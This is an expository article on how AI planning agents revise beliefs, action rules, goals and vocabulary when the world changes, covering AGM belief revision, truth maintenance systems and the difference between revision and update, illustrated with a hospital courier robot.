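# How agents revise beliefs, rules, goals and problem formulations when the world departs from their model

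## What an agent can revise, and five ways its world can change

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A planning agent predicts the results of its actions before taking them, and picks a sequence that should achieve its goals. Warehouse robots and planetary rovers can work this way, and language models that operate a computer for a user can do so more loosely. All of them rely on a description of the world, and sooner or later the world departs from it. Several fields study what the agent should do then, each concerned with a different part of the description.

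An agent model, meaning everything the agent plans with, has four parts. Its beliefs about the state are sentences about how things currently stand, such as "the lift works". Its rules state when the agent can take an action and what effects the action has. Its goals describe how things should end up. Its vocabulary is the stock of predicates (words for properties and relations, such as "open" or "inside"), objects and actions in which the agent states the other three. The vocabulary limits the other parts because an agent cannot believe or want anything it has no term for. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) build their agent on this dependence in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, expressing its facts, rules, goals and actions in one formal language. "Believe" and "want" are technical words here. A robot believes that the lift works if its planner treats that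 sentence as true.

### The planning problem in symbols

Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, write a planning problem as

P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩

and the four symbols line up with the four parts of the agent model.

- F is the set of fluents, yes-or-no facts whose truth can vary over time. It makes up most of the vocabulary. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, so n fluents allow 2ⁿ states. Call the set of all states S.
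- A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), which must hold before the agent can take it, add effects Add(a), which it makes true, delete effects Del(a), which it makes false, and a cost c(a). These are the rules.
- I, one of the states in S, is the initial state. It holds the agent's beliefs about where things stand when planning begins.
- G is the goal formula, here a set of fluents that must all be true at the end.

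A transition function γ gives the state that results from taking action a in state s:

γ(s, a) = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The next state is s with everything the action makes false removed, everything it makes true added, and the rest unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and whose final state contains all of G. The initial state I is the state the agent believes it is in, and γ describes how it believes its actions work, so a plan can meet this definition and still fail when the agent carries it out.

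### A courier robot

At 11:20 a hospital courier robot leaves a ward with a sample that it must deliver to Lab 2 by noon. Its initial state is I = {on ward floor, carrying sample, lift works}. Its goal is G = {sample in Lab 2}, and three actions are enough to reach it.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride lift | on ward floor, lift works | on lab floor | on ward floor |
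| Swipe badge | on lab floor | door open | nothing |
| Hand over | on lab floor, door open, carrying sample | sample in Lab 2 | carrying sample |

Riding the lift changes state I to {on lab floor, carrying sample, lift works}. Swiping the badge adds "door open", and handing over the sample replaces "carrying sample" with the goal, "sample in Lab 2". The basic formalism doesn't represent time, but if action costs are measured in minutes, "by noon" becomes a limit of 40 on the plan's total cost.

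Real robots run this errand. In the Tartu University Hospital trial described in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, the route from intensive care to the lab led through two semi-automated doors, one of which opened to an RFID tag, a chip that works much like a badge. Lifts and doors also cause trouble. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* reports success rates of 88 to 95 percent for single lift rides and door openings, but the robot completed only 88.6 percent of 79 whole tasks in a care home and 80 percent of 40 in an office building. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, an intensive-care nurse near Seattle said that the robot Moxi got lost between floors and hesitated in front of lifts, so staff would not give it blood samples. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, replied that the deployment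 had helped it improve how the robot uses lifts. These reports don't show how often a wrong model caused the failure, since a robot can also fail because its arm misses the button.

Planning formalisms of this kind treat any fluent missing from a state as false. Logicians represent beliefs as sentences, which also allows an agent to have no view on a matter. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it must be true whenever they all are. For example, "the sample will arrive by noon" is a consequence of "the lift works" and "if the lift works, the sample will arrive by noon". A set is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Adding "the sample will not arrive by noon" to the two sentences about the lift makes the set inconsistent. In classical logic every sentence follows from an inconsistent set, so the beliefs become useless as a guide to action.

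The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines a possible world as a maximal consistent set of sentences. Such a set contains as many sentences as it can without contradiction, so it settles every question the language can express. If the only basic sentences are "the lift works" and "the door is open", there are four possible worlds, and a robot that believes the lift works but has no view on the door considers two of them possible. The vocabulary determines how many worlds there are, so a robot cannot be unsure about something it has no word for.

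### Five changes

Here are five things that can go differently from what the courier's model implies.

| | What happens | Part of the model | Research tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The lift was already out of order when the robot set off | Beliefs | Belief revision |
| B | The lift breaks during the trip | Beliefs | Belief update |
| C | The lab door now needs a badge and a code | Rules | Action-model repair |
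| D | The ward withdraws the order and places another | Goals | Intention and goal reasoning |
| E | Samples must now stay under "chain of custody" | Vocabulary | Problem reformulation |

The robot in front of the broken lift may have exactly the same evidence in A as in B. In A its initial state was wrong from the start, so it has a mistake to correct. In B its belief was true at 11:20 and became false later. Suppose a porter reported sending another sample down by that lift at 11:20. If the lift was already broken then, the report is now suspect, but if it broke at 11:30, the robot has no new reason to doubt the report. The AGM model of 1985, the dominant theory of belief revision, has no explicit representation of time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Planning researchers also alter initial states, but mostly to ask what-if questions. Pozanco and colleagues describe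 work on finding the facts that would have to be different for an unsolvable problem to have a plan, and work on identifying facts worth monitoring because a change in them would make a better plan possible.

At the coded door, the robot's rule for swiping makes a false prediction. The rule lists "door open" among its effects, but the door stays shut. The robot's beliefs about its position and its badge are still correct. According to Pozanco and colleagues, research on repairing such rules has concentrated on deleting actions or changing the preconditions and effects of existing ones, and does not build new actions from scratch. Change C therefore suits these methods only if the robot already has an action for keying in a code and a fluent for knowing the code. We assume it has both from using a pharmacy door elsewhere in the building. A robot that had never dealt with codes would also lack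 the vocabulary to represent the keypad.

When the ward withdraws its order, the robot's plan becomes pointless, even though every belief and rule it used for the trip may still be correct. Research on intentions covers when an agent should keep or drop a commitment. Goal reasoning, which includes goal-driven autonomy, covers agents that produce or change their own goals. Change D is a relatively easy case because someone gives the robot its new goal. Pozanco and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a truck carrying two packages has burned more fuel than expected. It might deliver only one package, or unload both before reaching their destinations. Planners have long been able to choose among goals of different value, but most such methods require someone to list the permitted goals in advance.

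Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held a sample and when, which a court may ask for. The courier has no fluent for a holder, a signature or a handover, so nobody can give it the new requirement as a belief, a rule or a goal until its vocabulary grows. Planning research offers little help here. Pozanco and colleagues observe that researchers seldom treat the set of fluents as something to modify, and single out one recent exception, work by Corrêa and others that lets actions create and remove objects. When actions can do this, no algorithm can determine in general whether a problem is unsolvable. Adding an object of a familiar kind, such as a second truck, is also much less than adding a new concept.

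*RAPid-Learn* (2022), a framework for agents that learn to recover from surprises, does allow for new concepts. It defines a novelty as a tuple of new entities, predicates, states and operators (actions). But it also assumes that the novelty brings the agent to an impasse, where a plan that looked sound fails in execution. Change E need not cause an impasse. The courier can leave the sample on an unattended counter inside Lab 2 and register complete success, even though the sample has become worthless as evidence. The robot observes what it expected to observe, so there is no discrepancy to trigger a search for the fault.

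Changes can also be sorted in ways other than by the part of the model they break. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) sorts them by what changes outside the agent: space, the things in it, the processes that alter those things, or the constraints on what can occur. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), whose software injects changes into a grid world, takes the same approach, with categories such as layout, entities and action costs. This suits people who build test environments. It is less useful for deciding what an agent should revise, because the keypad is the same change to the building whether or not the robot knows about codes.

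The traditions in the table have also developed largely separately. Langley listed eight lines of research relevant to the problem, including theory revision and problem reformulation, and judged that none was enough by itself. In 2026, Pozanco and colleagues still found very few planning architectures that combine even two kinds of change.

### Unanticipated by the designer, novel to the agent

An unanticipated change is one for which the designer supplied no hypothesis, rule, goal or term. Not every surprising change is unanticipated. The courier's designer included "lift works" as a fluent, which can be false, so a broken lift may surprise the robot without being unanticipated. The same is true of a replaced order if the designer gave the robot a way to receive new ones. The coded door is unanticipated if nobody supplied the hypothesis that a door's requirements might change, and chain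 of custody is unanticipated however the definition is read.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a careful designer cannot anticipate everything, using a hospital delivery robot as one of its examples. People will invent things after the robot goes into service. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, customers put robots in places the developers never saw, and attackers look for what the developers missed. The hardest reason to get around is that even if developers listed every single event, the number of ways events can coincide grows exponentially, beyond what any testing can cover.

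Marron and colleagues think that a designer can prepare for the unforeseen with general rules, such as slowing down when the robot cannot make sense of what is happening. Such a rule is useful for guiding the robot's behavior while its model is wrong, but it does not correct the model or make the change an anticipated one. Under their definition, an event also counts as unexpected if the system has the relevant concept but cannot connect the event to it at run time. For example, a courier robot with a fluent for a broken lift may roll past a handwritten "out of order" sign because it cannot read it.

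Novelty depends on the agent, because different agents' models make different assumptions. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, defined novelties as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the external world, according to *NovPhy* (2023). Goel and colleagues consider something novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it knows. If the layout of a room is flipped, the change is novel for an agent that navigates by a fixed layout, but may not be for one that measures distances with a laser scanner. Novelty can also be harmless. The height of a lamp is a new concept for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it does not affect how the robot cleans the floor.

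Muhammad and colleagues distinguish four cases, which can be illustrated by four courier robots from different makers at the lab door. The first remembers a door with a badge reader and a keypad. The second has never encountered one, but has already inferred from the pharmacy door that a lab door might also need a code. The door is not novel to either robot. The third could reach that conclusion in principle, but would need far longer than it has before noon, so for practical purposes the door is novel to it. The fourth has no concept of a code and could never reach that conclusion. The first robot's designer may never have thought about keypads, so a change can be unanticipated by the designer without being novel to the agent.

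An agent can also be wrong about what is new. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) distinguishes novelty in the world, novelty in what the sensors receive, and the agent's judgment of what is new. In ignored novelty, the world or the observation is new but the agent does not class it as such, as with the courier that leaves its sample on the counter. In faux novelty, the world has not changed, but the observation is new or the agent judges it to be, as when a smear on the camera makes a familiar lift look strange.

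Recent work on language models defines novelty even more narrowly, relative to a single successful run. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They take a successful run, identify an assumption it relied on, such as being able to write files to a certain folder, and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The change would not affect a run that saved its files elsewhere. They keep the instruction and the test for success fixed, so their definition covers the broken lift and the coded door, but not a withdrawn order or a custody requirement that changes what counts as a successful delivery.

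## Revising beliefs that new information contradicts

In change A, the courier robot is still on the ward floor at noon, waiting for a lift that was already out of order when it set off. Three sentences describe the robot's trouble:

- The lift works.
- If the lift works, I arrive by noon.
- I did not arrive by noon.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. If the robot trusts its clock, logic requires it to give up its belief about the lift, the conditional that connects the lift with arriving on time, or both, but does not determine which.

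Belief revision is the study of such choices. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes to legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set K, which contains all its own logical consequences. Writing Cn(X) for the set of everything that follows from X, this means K = Cn(K). A courier that believes the lift works therefore also believes "the lift works or the lab is on fire" and infinitely many other sentences, more than any robot could store. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the idealisation by reading K as everything the agent is committed to believing, including consequences it hasn't worked out.

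There are three ways to change a belief set.

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. It is defined as Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and whatever else has to go so that p no longer follows. It adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of a consistent result.

Expansion has only one possible outcome, while contraction and revision usually have many. The Levi identity reduces revision to the other two operations, with ¬p standing for "not p":

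K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept "I did not arrive by noon", the courier robot first gives up "I arrive by noon" and then adds the new sentence. If it added the new sentence first, its belief set would become inconsistent and so contain every sentence in the language, and the robot could not tell from it which beliefs it had held before.

### The postulates

AGM sets out conditions that any rational revision should meet. Six of them are basic.

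| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent keeps all its old beliefs |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can make the agent's beliefs inconsistent |
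| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, cover two-part inputs. Together they imply that if K ∗ p leaves q possible, then revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q. Suppose the courier learns that it is late, and its revised beliefs leave open whether the corridor is dark. It should then end up with the same beliefs whether it revises by "I am late and the corridor is dark" or revises by "I am late" and then adds "the corridor is dark".

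These conditions are weaker than they look, because vacuity protects old beliefs only when the new information doesn't contradict them. An agent can satisfy all eight postulates even if, whenever there is a contradiction, it discards everything it believed and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. A courier built this way would forget where Lab 2 is when it discovered that it was late. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) reports that the logician Hans Rott calls this kind of revision "amnesic". Rohit Parikh and others have proposed extra postulates, compatible with AGM, to protect beliefs that are irrelevant to the input. The original eight only rule operators out, and *General Belief Revision*, by Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, notes that beyond these constraints the approach provides no guidance on how to construct a particular operator.

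### Partial meet contraction

The Levi identity turns any contraction operation into a revision operation. The main construction in the 1985 paper is partial meet contraction, which has three steps.

1. Find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of K that does not imply p, but would imply p if any other sentence of K were put back. K ⊥ p is the set of all remainders.
2. Apply a selection function σ, which picks the best remainder, or several if they are equally good.
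3. Keep only what the selected remainders have in common: K ÷ p = ⋂ σ(K ⊥ p).

If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

The steps are easiest to follow on a belief base, a set of explicitly held sentences that does not include everything that follows from them. The courier's base is {the lift works; if the lift works, I arrive by noon}. Before adding the news, the courier has to contract the base by "I arrive by noon". Only the two sentences together imply this, so there are two remainders, each containing one sentence.

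| Remainder selected | Left after contraction | Conclusion after adding "I did not arrive by noon" |
|---|---|---|
| The one with "the lift works" | The lift works | A working lift was not enough to get me there |
| The one with the conditional | If the lift works, I arrive by noon | The lift does not work |
| Both | Nothing | At least one of the two beliefs was false |

All three rows are partial meet contractions. If the base also contained "the sample is in my tray", both remainders would include that sentence, so the robot would keep it whichever row it chose.

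The intersection of several remainders keeps less than any one of them, but always selecting exactly one remainder of a belief set creates unwarranted beliefs, as Doyle (1991) describes in *Rational Belief Revision*. Because the courier robot believes "I arrive by noon", its belief set also contains "I arrive by noon or the pharmacist is on holiday" and "I arrive by noon or the pharmacist is not on holiday". A remainder can't contain both, since together they imply that the robot arrives by noon. It must contain one of them, because it is as large as it can be. When the robot adds "I did not arrive by noon", it therefore forms a belief about whether the pharmacist is on holiday, and likewise about everything else its language can express. Selecting every remainder instead discards too much, which produces amnesic revision. Doyle also reports Bernhard Nebel's result that picking a single remainder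 of a belief base does not create these unwarranted beliefs.

Alchourrón and colleagues proved that partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six basic postulates for contraction. Five of these resemble postulates in the table above. The sixth, Recovery, discussed below, has caused most of the problems.

### Entrenchment and spheres

A selection function can be completely arbitrary. It might blame the lift when the robot is late with blood and the conditional when it is late with urine. Gärdenfors proposed to make the choice orderly by ranking beliefs according to their entrenchment, which is how reluctantly the agent gives them up. Write p ≤ q if q is at least as entrenched as p. The ordering has to be transitive. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent can't drop q while keeping p. The conjunction "p and q" is as easy to give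 up as the weaker of its two parts. Sentences the agent does not believe are at the bottom of the ordering, and only logical truths are at the top. When the agent contracts by a sentence p that is not a logical truth, a belief q survives if

p < (p or q)

which means that "p or q" is strictly more entrenched than p.

Adam Grove gave a more visual account in 1988, using possible worlds. The worlds the agent considers possible are in a small circle, surrounded by larger circles that take in less and less plausible worlds. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest circle that contains any worlds where p is true, and then believes whatever holds in all the p-worlds inside it. The courier has four worlds to rank, because there are only two basic sentences, one about the lift and one about the arrival. The distances below are made up for two different hospitals.

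| World | Distance with one lift | Distance with a spare lift |
|---|---|---|
| Lift works, robot on time | 0 | 0 |
| Lift broken, robot late | 1 | 3 |
| Lift works, robot late | 2 | 2 |
| Lift broken, robot on time | 3 | 1 |

In the hospital with one lift, the nearest world in which the robot is late is the one where the lift is broken, so the robot concludes that the lift is broken.

The entrenchment test gives the same result. A belief's entrenchment is the distance to the nearest world in which it is false, so "the lift works" and "I arrive by noon" both have entrenchment 1, and the conditional has 2. A belief survives if and only if its disjunction with "I arrive by noon" is more entrenched than "I arrive by noon" alone. "I arrive by noon or the lift works" has entrenchment 1, so the robot gives up the belief about the lift. "I arrive by noon, or if the lift works I arrive by noon" is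 logically equivalent to the conditional, which has entrenchment 2, so the robot keeps the conditional. If the distances 1 and 2 were swapped, the robot would keep believing that the lift works and give up the conditional.

The spare-lift column shows why comparing two beliefs directly isn't always enough. "The lift works" is again less entrenched than the conditional, at 1 against 2, but the robot keeps this belief because the lift works in the nearest world where the robot is late. This is sensible because, with a spare lift in the building, one broken lift would not have made the robot late, so its lateness is poor evidence of a breakdown.

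Grove proved that revision with spheres is equivalent to partial meet revision in which a transitive preference relation selects the remainders. Revision based on entrenchment gives the same operations, which are exactly those that satisfy all eight revision postulates. Amnesic revision is the special case in which every world outside the innermost sphere is equally far away.

### Does a belief come back with what it implied?

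Recovery states that if an agent gives up p and then adds it again, it gets all its old beliefs back:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs, and it fits some everyday cases. Someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, seems to return to their original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery now requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only evidence for both is the novel.

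Logical closure causes this problem. Because the reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, the belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". This conditional doesn't help support the claim that she had a child, so it is in every remainder and is still there after the contraction. When "Cleopatra had a child" is added back, it and the conditional together imply that she had a son, so the reader believes that again too. The novel was the reader's only reason to believe the conditional, but a belief set doesn't record reasons.

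Attempts to fix the problem within belief sets have not gone well. On belief sets, the Core-retainment postulate implies Recovery, even though it looks weaker because it only requires that every belief the agent drops contributed in some way to its believing p. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, under severe withdrawal she can't give up at least one of these beliefs without losing the other. The Encyclopedia's 2026 revision lists a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem, and Almeida and Casals find no widely accepted weaker postulate to replace Recovery in their August 2026 survey, *From Doyle to AGM*.

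Belief bases handle the Cleopatra example easily. If the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" as separate sentences, giving up the belief that she had a child means removing both, since each implies it. The conditional was never in the base, so adding "she had a child" afterwards adds only that sentence and doesn't restore the other two.

Bases can also distinguish between agents that believe the same things for different reasons. Suppose one courier holds "the lift works" and "I arrive by noon" as separate beliefs, because a dispatcher told it both. Another holds "the lift works" and "if the lift works, I arrive by noon", and derives "I arrive by noon" from them. Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the lift is broken, the first courier still expects to arrive by noon, while the second no longer has a view on whether it will. In AGM, the two couriers would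 need different selection functions to reach these different results.

Using a base makes the results depend on how someone wrote the beliefs down. If the base contains "she had a son and a daughter" as a single sentence, an agent that doubts either half loses both. Doyle points to a worse case in Nebel's version of base revision, where a change can replace the whole base with one new sentence and a later contraction can then remove all of it. For a robot this drawback seems acceptable, since an engineer can check how the base is divided up but cannot check an infinite set. The dispute also matters less for revision than for contraction. Once the courier has added "I did not arrive by noon", every sentence of the form "if I arrived by noon, then ..." follows trivially, so keeping such sentences does no harm. Recovery causes trouble when an agent withdraws a belief and later regains it.

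### Must new information always win?

According to the Encyclopedia, Success is the most controversial of the six basic revision postulates. If the input contradicts itself, an agent that obeys Success will believe everything. Even when the input is consistent, the agent may have good reason to reject it. The courier's clock might be fast, or its position sensor might have failed to register that it is already in the lab. Almeida and Casals add that a new sentence overrides well-entrenched beliefs when it arrives but has no special priority afterwards. If one clock reads 12:05 and another then reads 11:50, the courier has to believe each in turn.

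In semi-revision, the agent can reject the input. An agent with a belief base first adds the new sentence, even if this makes the base inconsistent, and then restores consistency by removing whatever is least valuable. The courier would briefly have all three sentences in its base and could drop "I did not arrive by noon" if it trusted its clock less than its other beliefs. This version only works on bases because all inconsistent belief sets are the same. An agent with a belief set has to decide whether to accept the sentence before adding it.

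In Makinson's screened revision, the agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to change. It accepts an input only if the input is consistent with the core, and then revises only its other beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent ignores any input outside a set of credible sentences. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of an input. If someone tells the courier that it is late because Lab 2 has moved to another city, the courier can accept that it is late and ignore the claim about Lab 2.

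All of these need somebody to decide in advance what counts as core or credible, and a bad decision does damage in the cases where the agent most needs to learn. Suppose the designer had put "the lift works" in the courier's core. "I did not arrive by noon" is consistent with that, so the robot accepts it. But the robot can't give up its belief that the lift works, so it has to give up the conditional, which was true. If a porter then tells it that the lift is broken, it rejects the message.

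Defenders of the Success postulate can reply that AGM starts after the agent has decided to accept the input. Some operations already have these two steps, first deciding whether to accept a sentence and then applying an ordinary revision. This preserves the postulate, but AGM still lacks a method for deciding which inputs to accept, which a robot with unreliable sensors needs.

### Keeping a record of reasons

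Programmers had working systems for revising beliefs before AGM existed. At MIT in the late 1970s, Jon Doyle built the truth maintenance system, which he described as combining a way to record the justifications for a program's beliefs with procedures for updating those beliefs. The system stores each belief as a node marked IN (currently believed) or OUT (not believed) and links it to the beliefs that support it.

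The courier's belief "I arrive by noon" would be IN because it is supported by "the lift works" and the conditional. "The lift works" could be a default, which stays IN as long as "someone has reported a fault" is OUT. Doyle called such arrangements non-monotonic because adding one belief can remove another.

1. "I did not arrive by noon" comes IN and contradicts "I arrive by noon".
2. The system follows the links back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, which are the belief about the lift and the conditional.
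3. It withdraws one of them, say "the lift works".
4. It follows the links forward and switches OUT every belief that has lost its only support, such as "I can take the lift back to the ward". Beliefs with another justification stay IN.

Tracing a contradiction back through the links to the assumptions behind it is called dependency-directed backtracking. Older programs backtracked chronologically, undoing their latest assumption first. If the robot had worked that way, and had most recently assumed that the linen cupboard was locked, it would have withdrawn that assumption before reconsidering the one about the lift.

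Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 tracks several sets of assumptions at once and lists the combinations that lead to a contradiction, called "nogoods". After noon, the belief about the lift and the conditional would together be a nogood. The courier would not have to choose between them immediately and could look for a plan that works either way, such as calling a porter.

Dependency records resemble kernel contraction, a later construction for belief bases. A kernel for p is a minimal set of sentences that implies p. To give up p, the agent removes at least one sentence from every kernel. The courier's only kernel for "I arrive by noon" consists of the two assumptions that the truth maintenance system finds in its second step. Almeida and Casals treat kernel contraction as the theory that formalised what these programs were already doing. Every partial meet contraction on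 a belief base is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

Exact AGM operations are co-NP-complete in general, according to Almeida and Casals, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A truth maintenance system also saves computation by following only the links in its records, though it can then miss a conflict that those links don't reveal. Even so, most systems from this period ran only on toy problems. The survey names two exceptions that reached real use, the expert system DART and the diagnostic program GDE. In the courier's case, the records only narrow the suspects to two, and the system still needs some way to choose between them.

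### Where the ordering comes from

The result in change A depended entirely on the distances in the table. AGM defines how to use such an ordering but takes the ordering as an input. Gärdenfors advised keeping beliefs with more explanatory power, which generally means giving up a single fact before a law of nature. This would help the courier in change A, where the general conditional is true and the particular belief about the lift is false, but it would mislead the robot at the coded door in change C, where the general claim "swiping my badge opens the door" has become false.

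Doyle objected in 1991 that AGM needs a complete ranking of all sentences, while most of the knowledge in AI systems is too patchy and ambiguous to provide one. Doyle instead lets the agent use several partial preferences, which may conflict, and accepts that several revisions can be equally good. Lindström and Rabinowicz also allow several equally reasonable outcomes, by treating revision as a relation between belief sets instead of a function. Partial preferences are more realistic, but Doyle proved that no method of revising beliefs from them can satisfy every condition one would want of a rational way to combine them. *Belief Revision* raises the possibility that the rankings simply reflect personal preference.

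Thirty-five years later, Almeida and Casals still describe the problem of obtaining these preferences from users or data as underspecified. A hospital with good maintenance records could base the distances on how often its lifts fail and how often robots are late for other reasons, but it would have no records for a kind of failure that had never happened before. Even with a good initial ordering, the basic theory determines only the agent's new beliefs, not the new ordering it will need for its next revision.

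Probabilities can replace the ordering, but someone has to supply them too. Suppose the courier had given probability 0.02 to "lift broken, robot late" and 0.01 to "lift works, robot late". On learning that it is late, it would divide each number by their sum, 0.03, and give probability two thirds to the lift being broken. Standard conditioning also can't lower a probability of 1, so an agent can never give up a belief it is certain of, whereas AGM is designed for giving up such beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson showed in 2023 that the two approaches can be combined by allowing probabilities infinitesimally smaller than 1. For consistent inputs, the changes in the agent's full beliefs are then exactly AGM revisions.

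AGM also takes the language as given. Suppose the lift was working but a surgical team had reserved it for an emergency. If the courier's only basic sentences are about whether the lift works and whether it arrives, revision can lead it to believe that the lift is broken, or that the lift works but did not arrive. No ordering of the courier's four worlds can produce the true explanation. If the courier concludes that the lift is broken, it may report a fault that does not exist and still satisfy all eight postulates, which require beliefs to be consistent but not true. To consider the true explanation, it would need a term for a reserved lift, and AGM has no operation that adds one.

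## Corrected beliefs, changed facts and repeated revisions

In change B, the lift breaks down during the courier robot's trip, so a belief that was true at 11:20 is now out of date. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates suits every kind of belief change. They use "revision" for taking in new information about an unchanging world, and "update" for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed. In their view, the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe update.

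If there is only one lift, the robot ends up believing that the lift is out, whichever operation it uses. The operations lead to different beliefs when the robot is unsure about something else.

### Two lifts and one message

Suppose the ward has two lifts. The robot believes that exactly one is out of order but doesn't know which. It then receives the message "lift 1 is out".

| World | Lift 1 | Lift 2 | Possible before the message? |
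|---|---|---|---|
| Only lift 1 out | Out | Works | Yes |
| Only lift 2 out | Works | Out | Yes |
| Both out | Out | Out | No |
| Neither out | Works | Works | No |

Suppose first that nothing in the building has changed and the message identifies the lift that was out all along. The robot should therefore use revision. The message is true in two worlds, "only lift 1 out" and "both out", and the robot keeps whichever is closer to its belief set as a whole. The robot already considered "only lift 1 out" possible, so that world is at distance 0 and "both out" is further away. The robot concludes that lift 2 works.

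Now suppose that an engineer has just locked lift 1 out of service for an inspection, without checking whether it was working. This calls for update, in which the robot takes each world it considered possible and finds the closest world where the message is true. The closest world is the one in which the fewest lifts differ in condition.

- Starting from "only lift 1 out", the message is already true, so nothing changes.
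- Starting from "only lift 2 out", the closest world is "both out", one change away. "Only lift 1 out" is two changes away, because someone would also have to repair lift 2.

The robot now considers both "only lift 1 out" and "both out" possible, so it has no belief about whether lift 2 is working. This is sensible, because locking lift 1 is no evidence about lift 2.

Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, sets out the two rules side by side. Write [K] for the worlds the agent considers possible, [p] for the worlds in which p is true, and min([p], ≤) for the members of [p] that come first in the ordering ≤. Then

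revision: [K ∗ p] = min([p], ≤ₖ)

update: [K ⋄ p] = the union of min([p], ≤ᵥ) over every world v in [K]

Revision uses one ordering, ≤ₖ, centred on the whole belief set, while update uses a separate ordering ≤ᵥ for each possible world v. An agent can therefore update by revising each possible world as if it were its entire belief set, then pooling the results. If it considers only one world possible, this is the same as revision.

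Update violates the AGM postulate of vacuity. The message doesn't contradict the belief that exactly one lift is out, so vacuity would require the robot to keep that belief and conclude that lift 2 works. The corresponding postulate for update is weaker, and requires only that nothing changes if the agent already believes the message. An agent with inconsistent beliefs already believes every sentence, so by this postulate no update can make its beliefs consistent, whereas revision by any consistent sentence can.

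### An update predicts the effect of an action

The rule "use update when the world has changed" is still ambiguous. Suppose the robot sees lift 1 carrying a patient at 11:29 and then sees it break down at 11:30. Exactly one lift was out before the breakdown, and lift 1 was working, so lift 2 must have been out and now both are. Update can't reach this conclusion because it carries forward every world the robot considered possible, including the one in which lift 1 was already out. Revising by "lift 1 is out" is even worse because it leads the robot to believe that lift 2 works.

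| What has happened to lift 1 | Correct conclusion about lift 2 |
|---|---|
| It was out all along | Works |
| Someone has put it out of service, whatever its condition was | Unknown |
| It was working and has just broken down | Out |

In *Belief Update Revisited*, Lang uses a similar example, about two colleagues who may be in their offices, to argue that updating by p means predicting the effect of the action "make p true" without looking at the result, so p is not an observation. The courier's planner does this whenever it applies the transition function γ. If the action "lock lift 1" only deletes the fluent "lift 1 works", applying it to both possible states gives the two worlds in the update example. Lang also proves that an action can be an update only if repeating it changes nothing further, which excludes pressing a button that alternately switches a lift on and off.

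Lang attaches a time to every fluent and then handles the observed breakdown with ordinary revision. The robot believes that exactly one lift was out at 11:20 and that each lift tends to stay in the same condition. When it sees lift 1 working at 11:29, it concludes that lift 1 was also working at 11:20, so lift 2 was out then and still is. When lift 1 then breaks, the robot gives up only its expectation that lift 1 would keep working. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, explain why revision can cope with a changing world. Revision assumes that the truth of each sentence stays fixed, and "lift 1 was working at 11:29" remains true after lift 1 breaks.

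### Which operation does the robot need?

A robot that revises when it should update may wait with its sample at lift 2 when that lift is also out of order. Updating when it should revise is less dangerous in this example, because the robot only fails to learn that lift 2 works and may call a porter unnecessarily.

*Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) describes a case where update gives bizarre results. An agent knows that a beaker contains either an acid or a base, and dips in litmus paper, which turns blue. The agent should conclude that the liquid is a base. But under update it also keeps the possibility that the liquid was an acid, and has to explain the blue paper by some change, such as someone switching the contents of the beaker. An agent that can only update therefore can't learn what it should from a test.

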